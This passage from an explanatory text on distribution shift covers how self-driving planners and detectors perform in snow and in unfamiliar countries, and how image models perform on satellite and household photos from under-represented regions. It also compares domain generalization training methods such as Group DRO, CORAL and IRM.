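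They tested three planners, which are models that turn camera images into a path for the next four seconds. LTF predicts the path directly, DiffusionDrive refines rough candidate paths step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. They scored each planner out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, with heavy penalties for collisions and leaving the road. On redrawn images, LTF fell from 84.5 to 76.0, DiffusionDrive from 87.3 to 80.4 and GTRS-Dense from 87.9 to 82.9.

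Wang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic performance collapse", which is too strong for average losses of 6 to 10%. But some of the errors were serious. LTF's score for staying on the drivable part of the road fell from 92.4 to 87.5, and in one heavy snow scene its planned path ran into the kerb. Since the road was the same in both versions, the change in appearance must have caused these errors, unless the generator altered the scene in ways the researchers missed.

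One remedy tested was domain randomization, which adds artificially altered images to the training data. The planners trained on five of the styles and were tested on the other five. The second remedy was to replace the planner's image network with a frozen foundation model, DINOv3, and train only the parts after it, without any altered images.

| Planner | Loss without a remedy | Loss with domain randomization | Loss with frozen DINOv3 |
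|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

DINOv3 is much larger than the network it replaced in LTF, so size could account for some of the improvement. Freezing the model also matters. With a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF lost 2.2% when the foundation model stayed frozen and 7.5% when it was adjusted by training on driving data. The adjusted version scored slightly higher on ordinary images (86.8 against 86.4 on a standard test). Training apparently made it depend on details of the familiar data that the new styles changed.

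Mallak and Maalouf found the same advantage with other foundation models, another simulator and another way of scoring, so it is probably real. But neither team has shown that it solved winter driving. Wang and colleagues compare each plan with what was right in the original scene, where a human drove on a road without the added snow. This rewards a model for ignoring the weather, which it should do when finding the road but not when choosing a speed. A planner that sensibly slowed down for the snow would gain nothing and might lose points for slow progress.

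### Unfamiliar objects on a familiar road

Winter also creates situations that the planner has not learned to handle, such as a snowbank across half a lane, and an image network with frozen weights cannot fix this. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how driving models respond to objects and events outside their training data, though it does not test weather as such. The benchmark runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with computer-drawn towns. Researchers often test a model there on the same kinds of situation that it trained on, so a high score may reflect memorization.

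Fail2Drive has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, and 17 new scenario classes. Each of the 100 routes with something unfamiliar is paired with a familiar route in the same place with the same traffic. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the road in the familiar version and an animal crosses in the unfamiliar one.

Without pairing, a lower score on the new routes could have other causes, such as sharper bends or heavier traffic. With pairing, these affect both scores equally, so the difference comes from the one thing that changed. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a later model, gives the formula for the change in a measure M:

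100 × (M on the unfamiliar route − M on the familiar route) / M on the familiar route

The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, and their average success rate went from about 63% to 48%. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so almost all the new routes were solvable.

Some pairs of routes differ in more than familiarity. When the new route has a blocked road, its partner has no obstacle at all, so the drop in score includes the ordinary difficulty of dealing with an obstacle. These scenarios belong to the category with the largest losses. Among the four best models, a score that combines success with driving quality fell by 54% where the car had to do something new, such as waiting behind a blockage. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7% where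 it had to slow down or stop for something that looked different. Snow on a stop sign was one of the milder changes. Three of the four models coped with partly covered signs, but SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%, mostly because it stopped too far from the line.

Poor visibility cannot explain every failure. TransFuser++, the only one of the four models with both cameras and lidar, often drove into large, unfamiliar obstacles in its lane. They showed up clearly in the lidar data, but the model did not mark them as objects. In another test, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. All four models also drove into a wall with a picture of a road on it, which may look like a real road to a camera but registers as a solid surface in lidar data.

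Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to react to particular objects in the CARLA simulator but had not learned to distinguish free from occupied space in general. Their strongest evidence is PlanT 2.0, which gets the exact positions of objects from the simulator and so doesn't have to perceive them. Its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. The Waymo car in San Antonio had also detected the floodwater before it drove in, so better sensors would not have been enough in either case.

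So in winter driving, a lidar that works through snowfall helps only if the model responds properly to its measurements. Another scenario resembles Waslander's example of a car sliding through a stop sign. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles fail to yield when the model has the right of way. When the researchers used an ordinary car instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions.

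### From the simulator to real roads

Simulators are good at showing that a particular change causes a particular failure, because they can repeat the same drive with and without snow and safely test whether a car will hit a wall. Neither is possible on a real road. A failure in simulation is a useful warning, though it may come from unrealistic graphics and never occur on a real road. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in the CARLA simulator is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in reality. The claim that it is necessary is less certain than the claim that it is not sufficient, since a model that fails because of CARLA's graphics might still drive well on real roads.

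The BLIP-2 model's 99.1% success rate in snow is weaker evidence than it appears, because it covers runs of less than seven seconds. An hour contains 540 such runs, so at the same rate the car would fail about five times an hour. Wang and colleagues scored each planned path in open loop, which means the planner did not drive the car and its mistakes did not affect its later inputs. None of the three studies varied the grip of the road, and all of them tested research models much simpler than a commercial robotaxi's system. The studies also cannot show how often a given situation occurs in a real winter.

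A better simulator can narrow the gap. Waslander said that Waabi, a company developing self-driving trucks, trains its system on millions of simulated scenarios and that what the system learns works on real trucks "with very little modification". But he was speaking as an outsider, gave no figures, and did not say that the trucks had driven in snow.

### Waymo's preparations for winter

Waymo combines simulation with real driving and closed courses. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, which the company published in October 2025, describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy conditions in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. That is less than a thousandth of the 100 million driverless miles the company had driven by then. On closed courses, its engineers make cars lose traction on ice. They use simulation to continue testing after the snow has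 melted and to cover rare events, such as the heavy snow in New Orleans in early 2025.

Waymo's cars have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system for their sensors. According to Waymo, its software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road apart, and it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Cars can also share what they learn about the roads with the rest of the fleet in the same city. Ice can cause a concept shift when a model has no input for road conditions, and detecting and sharing those conditions addresses that gap. Waymo has not published figures on how reliably this works.

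Specialists agree more about how to make self-driving cars handle winter than about how much work remains. Waslander called snow and ice "just another domain we have to get to" in AutoTrader.ca's *ai is pushing autonomous driving tech to new heights* (2025). Czarnecki expects more training for unusual winter situations, but AutoTrader.ca's *edge cases are the final frontier for self driving vehicles* (2025) lists reduced traction and dirty sensors as problems that need other solutions. Waslander said in February 2025 that cars already recover well from a skid, but automated systems could not yet predict one. Research groups were trying to use camera or lidar data to judge the surface about a second ahead, so the car could slow down before slipping. If Waymo's surface recognition works as described, it does at least part of this.

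Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo also needs to learn how a car responds to its controls in different kinds of snow. He thought it crucial for Waymo to collect data in the US Northeast in all four seasons before carrying paying passengers there. In the same article, Eran Ofir, who runs the self-driving software company Imagry, warned that winter storms could cause trouble for cars that depend on detailed maps, as Waymo's do. Ofir has a commercial interest in this claim because Imagry sells a system that works without such maps, but snow does hide some of the features that maps record.

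In summer 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in falling snow or on snow-covered roads. A spokesperson said Waymo would pause service in weather beyond the system's scope. Waymo has since opened its service in Denver, which gets plenty of snow. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reported that selected riders could use it from 1 September, with more to follow. As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have confirmed whether it carries passengers there while it is snowing or pauses service, as it does for floods.

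*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that Waymo began testing there without a driver in October. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the region's snow and ice as a future test for Waymo and for Tesla, whose cars rely only on cameras. Waslander thinks camera-only driving in snow is possible, since people manage it, but expects it to take longer because the car has to infer the distances that lidar would measure.

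Waymo is allowing more time in Toronto, where it planned to start testing in October 2026 and carry its first passengers in 2028, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto under pilot program for self-driving vehicles* (2026). That would give it at least one full Canadian winter of driving before it takes passengers.

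## Driving models in a new country

In Toronto, Waymo's cars will have to handle Canadian roads as well as the Canadian winter. The roads are much like American ones, apart from speed limits in kilometres per hour. The differences are far greater when a driving model moves from Boston to Singapore, or from Pittsburgh to Munich.

### What changes at the border

Developers can look up much of what differs in a new country before they send a car there. The law sets which side of the road to drive on, what signs mean and the speed limits. Maps show lanes and junctions, and registration or sales figures show how big the local cars are. Developers can build these facts into a system or check that it has learned them.

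Other differences are in behaviour that no law specifies, such as how small a gap a cyclist in Munich will accept, or whether a driver in a narrow street will wait for an oncoming car or squeeze past. A developer can count pedestrians and cyclists in advance, but needs recordings or test drives to learn how they react to a car. Weather and the look of the streets may change at the same time.

Even a written traffic rule can cause a concept shift. On an empty road without lane markings, a car should keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, even if the camera image is the same. A model can drive correctly in both cities only if it also receives the country or the traffic direction as an input and has learned to use it.

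### Car sizes in Germany and the US

Around 2019 the best-selling vehicle in the US was a Ford pickup more than 5 metres long, while Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf, about a metre shorter. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this difference in size matters to a model that detects cars in lidar data. The model draws a three-dimensional box around each car, but the laser points cover only the sides facing the sensor, so it has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

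The researchers trained a detector called PointRCNN on each of five public datasets and tested it on all five. One dataset, KITTI, covers Karlsruhe and its surroundings in clear daytime weather, and another, from Waymo, covers Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A detection counted as correct only if the space shared by the predicted and true boxes was more than 70% of the space they covered together. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres in the Waymo data, the detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 out of 100 and the one trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

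The German detector found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. When the researchers gave each box the true size of its car, leaving its position and direction alone, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This gain slightly overstates the role of size, because using the true sizes also removes errors that a local detector makes. On data from Miami and Pittsburgh, the German detector with true sizes scored 65.7, more than the local detector's 57.8.

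If the outcome to predict is car size, this is close to a label shift. Large cars are more common in the US, but a car of a given size reflects laser pulses the same way in both countries. The average local car size can be used to correct the predictions, much as a lender facing a label shift can use the new overall default rate.

The correction, called statistical normalization, starts from the difference between the average car in the two places:

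Δ = (local height, width, length) − (training height, width, length)

The researchers added Δ to every labelled box in the training data, rescaled the laser points inside to fit, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This requires no labelled scenes from the new country. They also tried adding Δ directly to the trained detector's output boxes and, separately, training the detector further on ten labelled local scenes. The table shows scores for the same category of nearby, unobstructed cars. Argoverse is the dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, and nuScenes is from Boston and Singapore.

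| Training data → test data | No correction | Δ added to finished boxes | Statistical normalization | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

Statistical normalization recovered between 43% and 68% of the lost accuracy. Adding Δ to the finished boxes usually made detection worse, because the detector already adjusts its boxes partly to the cars it sees and the full correction overshoots. Using ten local scenes worked much better than normalization in two of the four cases and about equally well in the other two.

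The change of country explains only part of the loss. A detector trained on data collected around Palo Alto by the ride-hailing company Lyft scored 64.7 on the Waymo data, about 20 points below the local detector. Palo Alto is next to Mountain View, so different lidars probably explain more of that loss than geography does.

### Planners in four German cities and San Francisco

After a driving system locates the cars around it, it must decide where to drive. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone by giving planners a map and the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images. The learned planners had trained on nuPlan, a dataset of driving in the US and Singapore, and got no further training for the test.

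The 1,182 new scenarios came from drone recordings of real traffic: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 101 from Berlin and 180 from San Francisco. In each, the planner took the place of a recorded car for 15 seconds. The score, out of 100, combines safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and a serious violation reduces it to zero.

The team first checked the scoring rules on the human drivers in the recordings, who scored only about 65. In crowded streets, people safely pass closer to one another and leave their lanes more often than the rules allowed. The team therefore loosened several limits. For example, it cut the shortest permitted time to a collision from 1 second to 0.5 and let cars stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. The human drivers then scored 90.7. Under the original limits, the planners' losses would probably have looked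 even larger.

The planners represent three approaches. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Reinforcement learning trains it in a simulator by rewarding good driving. A rule-based planner follows instructions that engineers wrote. In the table, the German scores are averages weighted by the number of scenarios in each city.

| Planner | Approach | Familiar cities | San Francisco | German cities | All new scenarios |
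|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 86.5 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 77.8 | 42.7 | 48.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 59.5 | 32.8 | 36.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 40.3 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| Recorded human drivers | – | 96.4 | 94.0 | 90.1 | 90.7 |

In familiar cities, the score hardly distinguishes PLUTO from CaRL. In the new scenarios, CaRL scored almost twice as much.

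The imitation planners often failed by barely moving. In nearly half the scenarios, PlanTF and PLUTO covered less than a fifth of the distance the human drove. The Diffusion Planner moved more but caused a collision in 21% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for CaRL and PDM-Closed. Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously and rule-based ones cautiously. That fits the Diffusion Planner, but PLUTO caused collisions in only 11% of scenarios.

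An imitation planner learns which actions drivers took in which situations, not what they were trying to achieve. If its training data contain few crowds of pedestrians, it has little to copy when it encounters one. It may also have learned to rely on patterns that happen to hold locally, such as the layout of particular junctions. Human drivers rarely get into trouble, so the training data contain few examples of recovering from it, and the planner's small errors can build up.

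A second experiment supports this last point. The researchers randomly disturbed the car's steering and acceleration for about half a second at a time, as a gust of wind might. In familiar cities, the strongest disturbances reduced PlanTF's score from 84.3 to 42.7 and the Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9, but CaRL's only from 93.9 to 87.1. CaRL's training included random exploration, which forced it to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

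CaRL also had a scoring advantage because its training rewarded much the same progress, safety and comfort that the benchmark measures. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed was designed for similar goals and still lost almost half its score. Canevaro and colleagues tested only one reinforcement-learning planner, so they do not establish how much of CaRL's result is due to the reward and how much to practice or a more flexible model.

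The San Francisco scores help separate the effect of a new city from that of a new country. PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner lost more than half of their points there, even though the city is in the US. The cause could be the unfamiliar streets, the denser crowds or something in the conversion of the drone recordings. CaRL, PDM-Closed and PLUTO did clearly worse in Germany than in San Francisco, but nearly half of the German scenarios come from Sindelfingen, a town near Stuttgart. PLUTO scored 11.9 there and between 45.6 and 62.0 in the three other German cities.

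These scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. In the main test, other road users repeat their recorded movements and cannot react when the planner does something the original driver didn't. When the researchers made nearby cars follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0, and the two other imitation planners reached 49.4. CaRL's fell slightly, to 70.3. Real drivers react, so the main test probably exaggerates the weakness of imitation learning, though CaRL stayed ahead in both tests.

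### Practising on a local map

Newer work tries to replace local driving data with something cheaper. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that had learned by imitation in Boston in a simulation of Singapore. It reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenarios and left the road in 36%. In the reverse test, a planner from Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds.

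NOMAD builds a simulator from the new city's map and basic facts such as speed limits and traffic density. Copies of the planner then drive among one another in the simulator. They receive a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for colliding, leaving the road, or departing too far from the original planner's habits. The last penalty keeps their driving humanlike. After this training, the planner's success rate in Singapore rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version, and it left the road in about 1% of scenarios.

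By comparison, a planner that imitated 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore succeeded in only 55%. Practice in a simulated Boston helped much less than practice in a simulated Singapore, so the local map mattered as well as the extra training. This suggests that maps record much of the difference between the two cities, at least for staying on the road and reaching a destination.

But in the main tests the same planner controlled every moving vehicle, so the simulated traffic included no Singaporean drivers with different habits. The researchers acknowledge that a map captures little of local driving culture, and they do not claim that NOMAD is ready for real roads.

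Other teams have tried training on several other cities or on artificial images. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that further training on three other cities reduced a planner's sideways error in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, without any data from Singapore. This 35% reduction still leaves an error wider than a traffic lane. *CityGen* (2026) generates artificial street images in the style of the new city, using its map and sample pictures but no local labels. It reports improvements in perception and planning.

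### Tesla in China and the Netherlands

Companies usually enter a country by sending cars with human drivers to collect data. Waymo announced this step for Tokyo in April 2025. Tesla could not use this approach in China when it prepared Full Self-Driving, its supervised driver-assistance system, because Chinese law prevented it from sending local driving data to its training computers in the US, according to Electrek. Fortune (2025) reported chief executive Elon Musk as saying that Washington had also imposed limits and that engineers were training the system on internet videos of Chinese streets.

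Tesla released the software in China in February 2025. ITC.ua (2025), citing Reuters, reported that its functions were less advanced than in the US because Tesla lacked data on Chinese roads and traffic rules. Automotive World reported that drivers' accounts of errors soon spread on Chinese social media. Such posts cannot show how common the errors were.

Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties. Cars may use some of them only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic fine. The hours are posted on a sign, so a model that has only learned to recognize lanes cannot follow the rule. "The car has to know what time of day it is, read the sign," Musk said, as quoted by Notebookcheck. Tesla planned to add the lanes to its simulator for training.

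Tesla had local data in the Netherlands, and a regulator tested its driving system, FSD Supervised, before release. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. Tesla had to meet more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW notes elsewhere that the European software is not comparable to the American version, so a good record in the US would not have shown that the European version was safe.

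RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The result is encouraging, but it reflects the system together with an attentive driver, and RDW does not define a relevant incident. Fatal crashes are also so rare in rich countries that human drivers would probably have none in 24 million kilometres. Independent researchers have called the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW misleading (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). RDW replies that it checked Tesla's data and did not rely on them alone.

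The best-documented dispute in Europe concerned a written rule, the speed limit. Tesla's system could exceed it by up to 50%, and in June 2026 Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026). *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the margin to 10% in November. This reduces the system's top speed on a 50 km/h street from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla could fix this by changing a limit in the software, which is much easier than teaching a model how Dutch cyclists behave. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026).

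### Can varied training data replace local data?

Wayve, a British company, argues that a model trained on enough varied driving can manage in places it has never seen. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) sums up the company's tour as "One AI model. 90 cities. Zero retraining." By February 2026, Wayve said the total had reached more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan in a single year. These figures suggest that not every new city causes the kind of collapse seen in *Shift & Drift*, whose planners learned from a much narrower dataset.

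Independent research supports part of the argument. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), models trained on the more varied Waymo dataset left the road less often in nuPlan scenarios than models trained on nuPlan. Models trained on nuPlan also did clearly worse on the Waymo data than models trained on Waymo.

However, a model can encounter a new city in a country it already knows. Fabris appears to say in slides about Wayve's tour that 14% of the cities were absent from the training data and 47% had only sparse data from partners. Varese in Italy was one of the absent cities, but a model could have learned Italian signs and driving habits elsewhere in Italy. The number of cities also doesn't measure how often a person had to take over.

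When Wayve took its driving model from the UK to the US, it used 500 hours of American driving data collected over eight weeks, after which the model approached its British performance, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. That is very little data for a move that includes switching sides of the road, and it is good evidence that varied training reduces the data needed to adapt. The need for local data is also evidence that the model was not good enough on arrival. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues accept that large models can transfer to cities resembling those in their training data, but say that cities with very different traffic still require local demonstrations.

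Companies still need supervised testing even where they have plenty of local data. Uber and Wayve launched a robotaxi service in London, Wayve's home city, in September 2026 with people still behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*.

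## Image models in regions missing from their training data

Wayve collected local driving data when it took its model to the US. Developers of image models used worldwide cannot collect local data in every country, and usually train on whatever pictures are available, most of them from richer places. Researchers have measured the consequences using satellite images of land and buildings and photographs of household objects.

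### Land use seen from space

The Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a collection of satellite images from more than 200 countries. A model has to identify what a building or piece of land is used for, choosing from 62 categories such as "shopping mall" and "road bridge". Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted it in *WILDS* to test distribution shift across regions and years. They trained a model on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on images of other places, some from the same years and some from 2016 to 2018. All five regions in the table appear in the training data, but Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the others.

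| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Average accuracy fell by less than 7 points between the two periods, while accuracy in Africa fell by more than half. A shortage of African training images cannot explain the drop in Africa on its own, because the model did well on older images from there. Oceania had the highest accuracy in both periods, although *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that it supplied even fewer training images than Africa.

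Koh and colleagues suspect that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, whereas Africa looks more distinctive and may have changed more over those years. African images also show many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. This difference in the mix of categories is a label shift, but it probably affected the older images as well, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall.

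The newer images might also be harder to classify. To check, the researchers replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018 and kept the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and the average rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Training on recent images can therefore make the same kind of model much better at classifying newer images of Africa, though accuracy in the worst region was still about 9 points below the average.

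The WILDS benchmark cannot show how common such failures are, because it includes only datasets with a large drop in performance. It omits a dataset for recognizing objects in driving scenes from different places, because the change of location had little effect on performance.

### Why an average hides a weak region

A region with few test images has little effect on average accuracy. Judging from the FMoW scores, only about one in nine of the newer test images came from Africa. Even if the model had got every African image wrong, its average accuracy would have been about 49%.

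An average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In an invented example, four regions together supply 90% of the test images and a fifth region supplies the other 10%.

| | Four regions (90%) | Fifth region (10%) | Average | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56% | 32% | 53.6% | 32% |
| Model B | 54% | 44% | 53.0% | 44% |

Model A's average score is 0.6 points higher, but model B classifies 12 more images per 100 correctly in the fifth region. Researchers therefore often report a worst-group score, which is a model's score in the group where it performs worst.

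This score depends on how the researchers group the images, since a continent's average can hide a country where the model does poorly. *OT on the Map* (2026) splits FMoW by country because conditions vary so much within continents. But it keeps only the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which leaves out the places where a shortage of data would matter most.

### Estimating wealth in countries without surveys

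PovertyMap, another WILDS task, tests models on countries that are missing from the training data, whereas FMoW's training data includes at least some from every region. Governments and aid agencies need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between national surveys. A model that could estimate wealth from satellite images would help fill the gaps.

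The dataset covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. For each place, the model receives a satellite image, including the brightness of lights at night, and predicts a wealth index based on household possessions. It trains on 13 or 14 countries and is tested on four or five others. The researchers repeated this with five divisions of the countries and measured the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none.

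In new countries, the overall correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but it fell from 0.66 to 0.59 in urban areas and from 0.57 to 0.46 in rural ones. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in wealth that the predictions account for, and in rural areas it dropped from about 32% to 21%.

The overall correlation is much higher because cities are richer than the countryside. A model can score well by telling cities from villages, which doesn't help an agency choose between two villages. When the researchers spread the same amount of training data over all the countries, the rural correlation in the test countries was 0.60. The villages there were therefore no harder to assess, and the drop came from the lack of local examples.

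Part of the problem may be concept shift. In Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs are a sign of wealth and thatched roofs are a sign of poverty, but Koh and colleagues warn that a metal roof may indicate a poorer household in another country. Night lights are also less informative in the countryside, where most places are almost equally dark.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world, together with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial recognition systems and one research model on Dollar Street photographs in 117 categories, taken in 264 homes across 54 countries. A system counted as correct on a photograph if human judges accepted any of its five best guesses.

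The image models tested were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs from homes living on less than $50 a month, adjusted for local prices, than on those from homes living on more than $3,500. They were also about 15 to 20 points less accurate on photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on those from the US.

Objects with the same name can look very different. Several systems labeled a piece of soap in a Nepalese home as food, such as "cheese" or "bread". The soap in a British home came in a dispenser. The setting can also cause errors, for example when a toothbrush is in a home without a bathroom. These are covariate shifts, since the correct label is still "soap" or "toothbrush".

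DeVries and colleagues traced part of the problem to how researchers built their training sets. Three popular datasets contained few images from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Researchers had also used English words to search for images, and searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from searching in English. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) notes that datasets still overrepresent Western, English-speaking countries.

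For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues asked annotators to compare about 14,000 Dollar Street images with typical images of the same objects. The annotators marked texture as a distinguishing feature in 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of images from high-income homes. Texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects were most closely associated with the models' errors on images from low-income homes. A model trained to rely less on texture did 4.1 points better on low-income images with unusual textures, but only 0.8 points better overall.

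The same study found that the number of training images of an object hardly predicted how well models recognized it. But the count for stoves, for example, included stoves from everywhere, so the finding does not rule out a shortage of images of stoves in poor homes.

Some Dollar Street labels name an object's function rather than the object itself. A picture labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot, and one labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which a household in Malawi used to clean teeth. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used an automated comparison and found that, on average, 38% of the images in a category showed something other than what the label named. A model that answers "charcoal" has recognized the object but is marked wrong, so the measured gap between rich and poor homes partly reflects the labels. For a model that learned to call a clay pot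 a pot, a test that expects "refrigerator" involves a concept shift.

Local knowledge doesn't resolve every disputed label. Gustafson and colleagues asked people in six countries about labels that the first annotators had disputed. People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected these labels 49% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected them 47% of the time.

### Training methods for unseen environments

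Ordinary training, the empirical risk minimization described earlier, pools all the training images. Most domain generalization methods also use each image's environment, such as the country or year it came from. Three of the best known are below. R(e) is the model's average loss in environment e.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, tries to make the loss in the worst environment as small as possible:

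minimize the largest R(e) over all training environments e

During training, Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss. This makes sense if the model already does badly in training on the group where it will do badly later. In FMoW, however, Africa was one of the two regions where the model did best on images from the training years, so Group DRO applied to regions would probably have concentrated on Europe and Asia.

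Another approach is to make the environments look alike to the model. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer makes the prediction from them. CORAL adds a penalty when the features have different averages or vary together in different ways across environments:

minimize (average loss) + λ × (difference between the environments' features)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the features look the same in every region, the last layer cannot rely on regional peculiarities. But the penalty causes trouble under label shift, when some classes are more common in one region than in another. Suppose that single homes make up 30% of the images in one region and 10% in another. A feature that is 1 for a single home and 0 for anything else would average 0.3 in the first region and 0.1 in the second, so CORAL would penalize the model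 even though the feature identifies homes perfectly.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same last layer is best in every environment. If metal roofs indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another, the best last layer would use them differently in each country, so IRM should learn to ignore them. It should keep a feature such as paved roads if they indicate wealth everywhere. But if metal roofs indicate wealth in all the training countries, the IRM objective doesn't penalize using them, and the model may still fail in a new country.

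Koh and colleagues compared the three methods with ordinary training. The PovertyMap column gives the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Training method | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 32.3% | 0.45 |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 30.8% | 0.39 |
| CORAL | 50.5% | 31.7% | 0.44 |
| IRM | 50.8% | 30.0% | 0.43 |

None of them helped. The FMoW comparison is an incomplete test because the researchers used years, not regions, as the environments. Group DRO did help on another WILDS task, detecting toxic online comments that mention various demographic groups, where it raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%. That group was a minority in the training data, so giving it more weight addressed the problem directly.

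The results agreed with a larger comparison from the same year. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested ordinary training and eight alternatives on seven image datasets, each time hiding one environment until the final test. Earlier papers had used inconsistent conditions, so they gave every method the same networks, the same random cropping and recolouring of images, and the same number of tuning attempts. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

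Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the hidden environments, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for Group DRO. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three tuning procedures. Carefully tuned ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets.

One reason is that developers have to choose settings such as λ without seeing the new environment. On a set of handwritten digits whose colours are a misleading clue, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when researchers tuned each method on the new environment. When they tuned on the familiar environments instead, both scored about 52%. IRM therefore worked as intended only when tuned with information that developers would not normally have.

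Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility of better methods. They also questioned the realism of some of the datasets, in which a model must recognize cartoons after training on other kinds of image. WILDS is more realistic, and ordinary training was hard to outperform there too.

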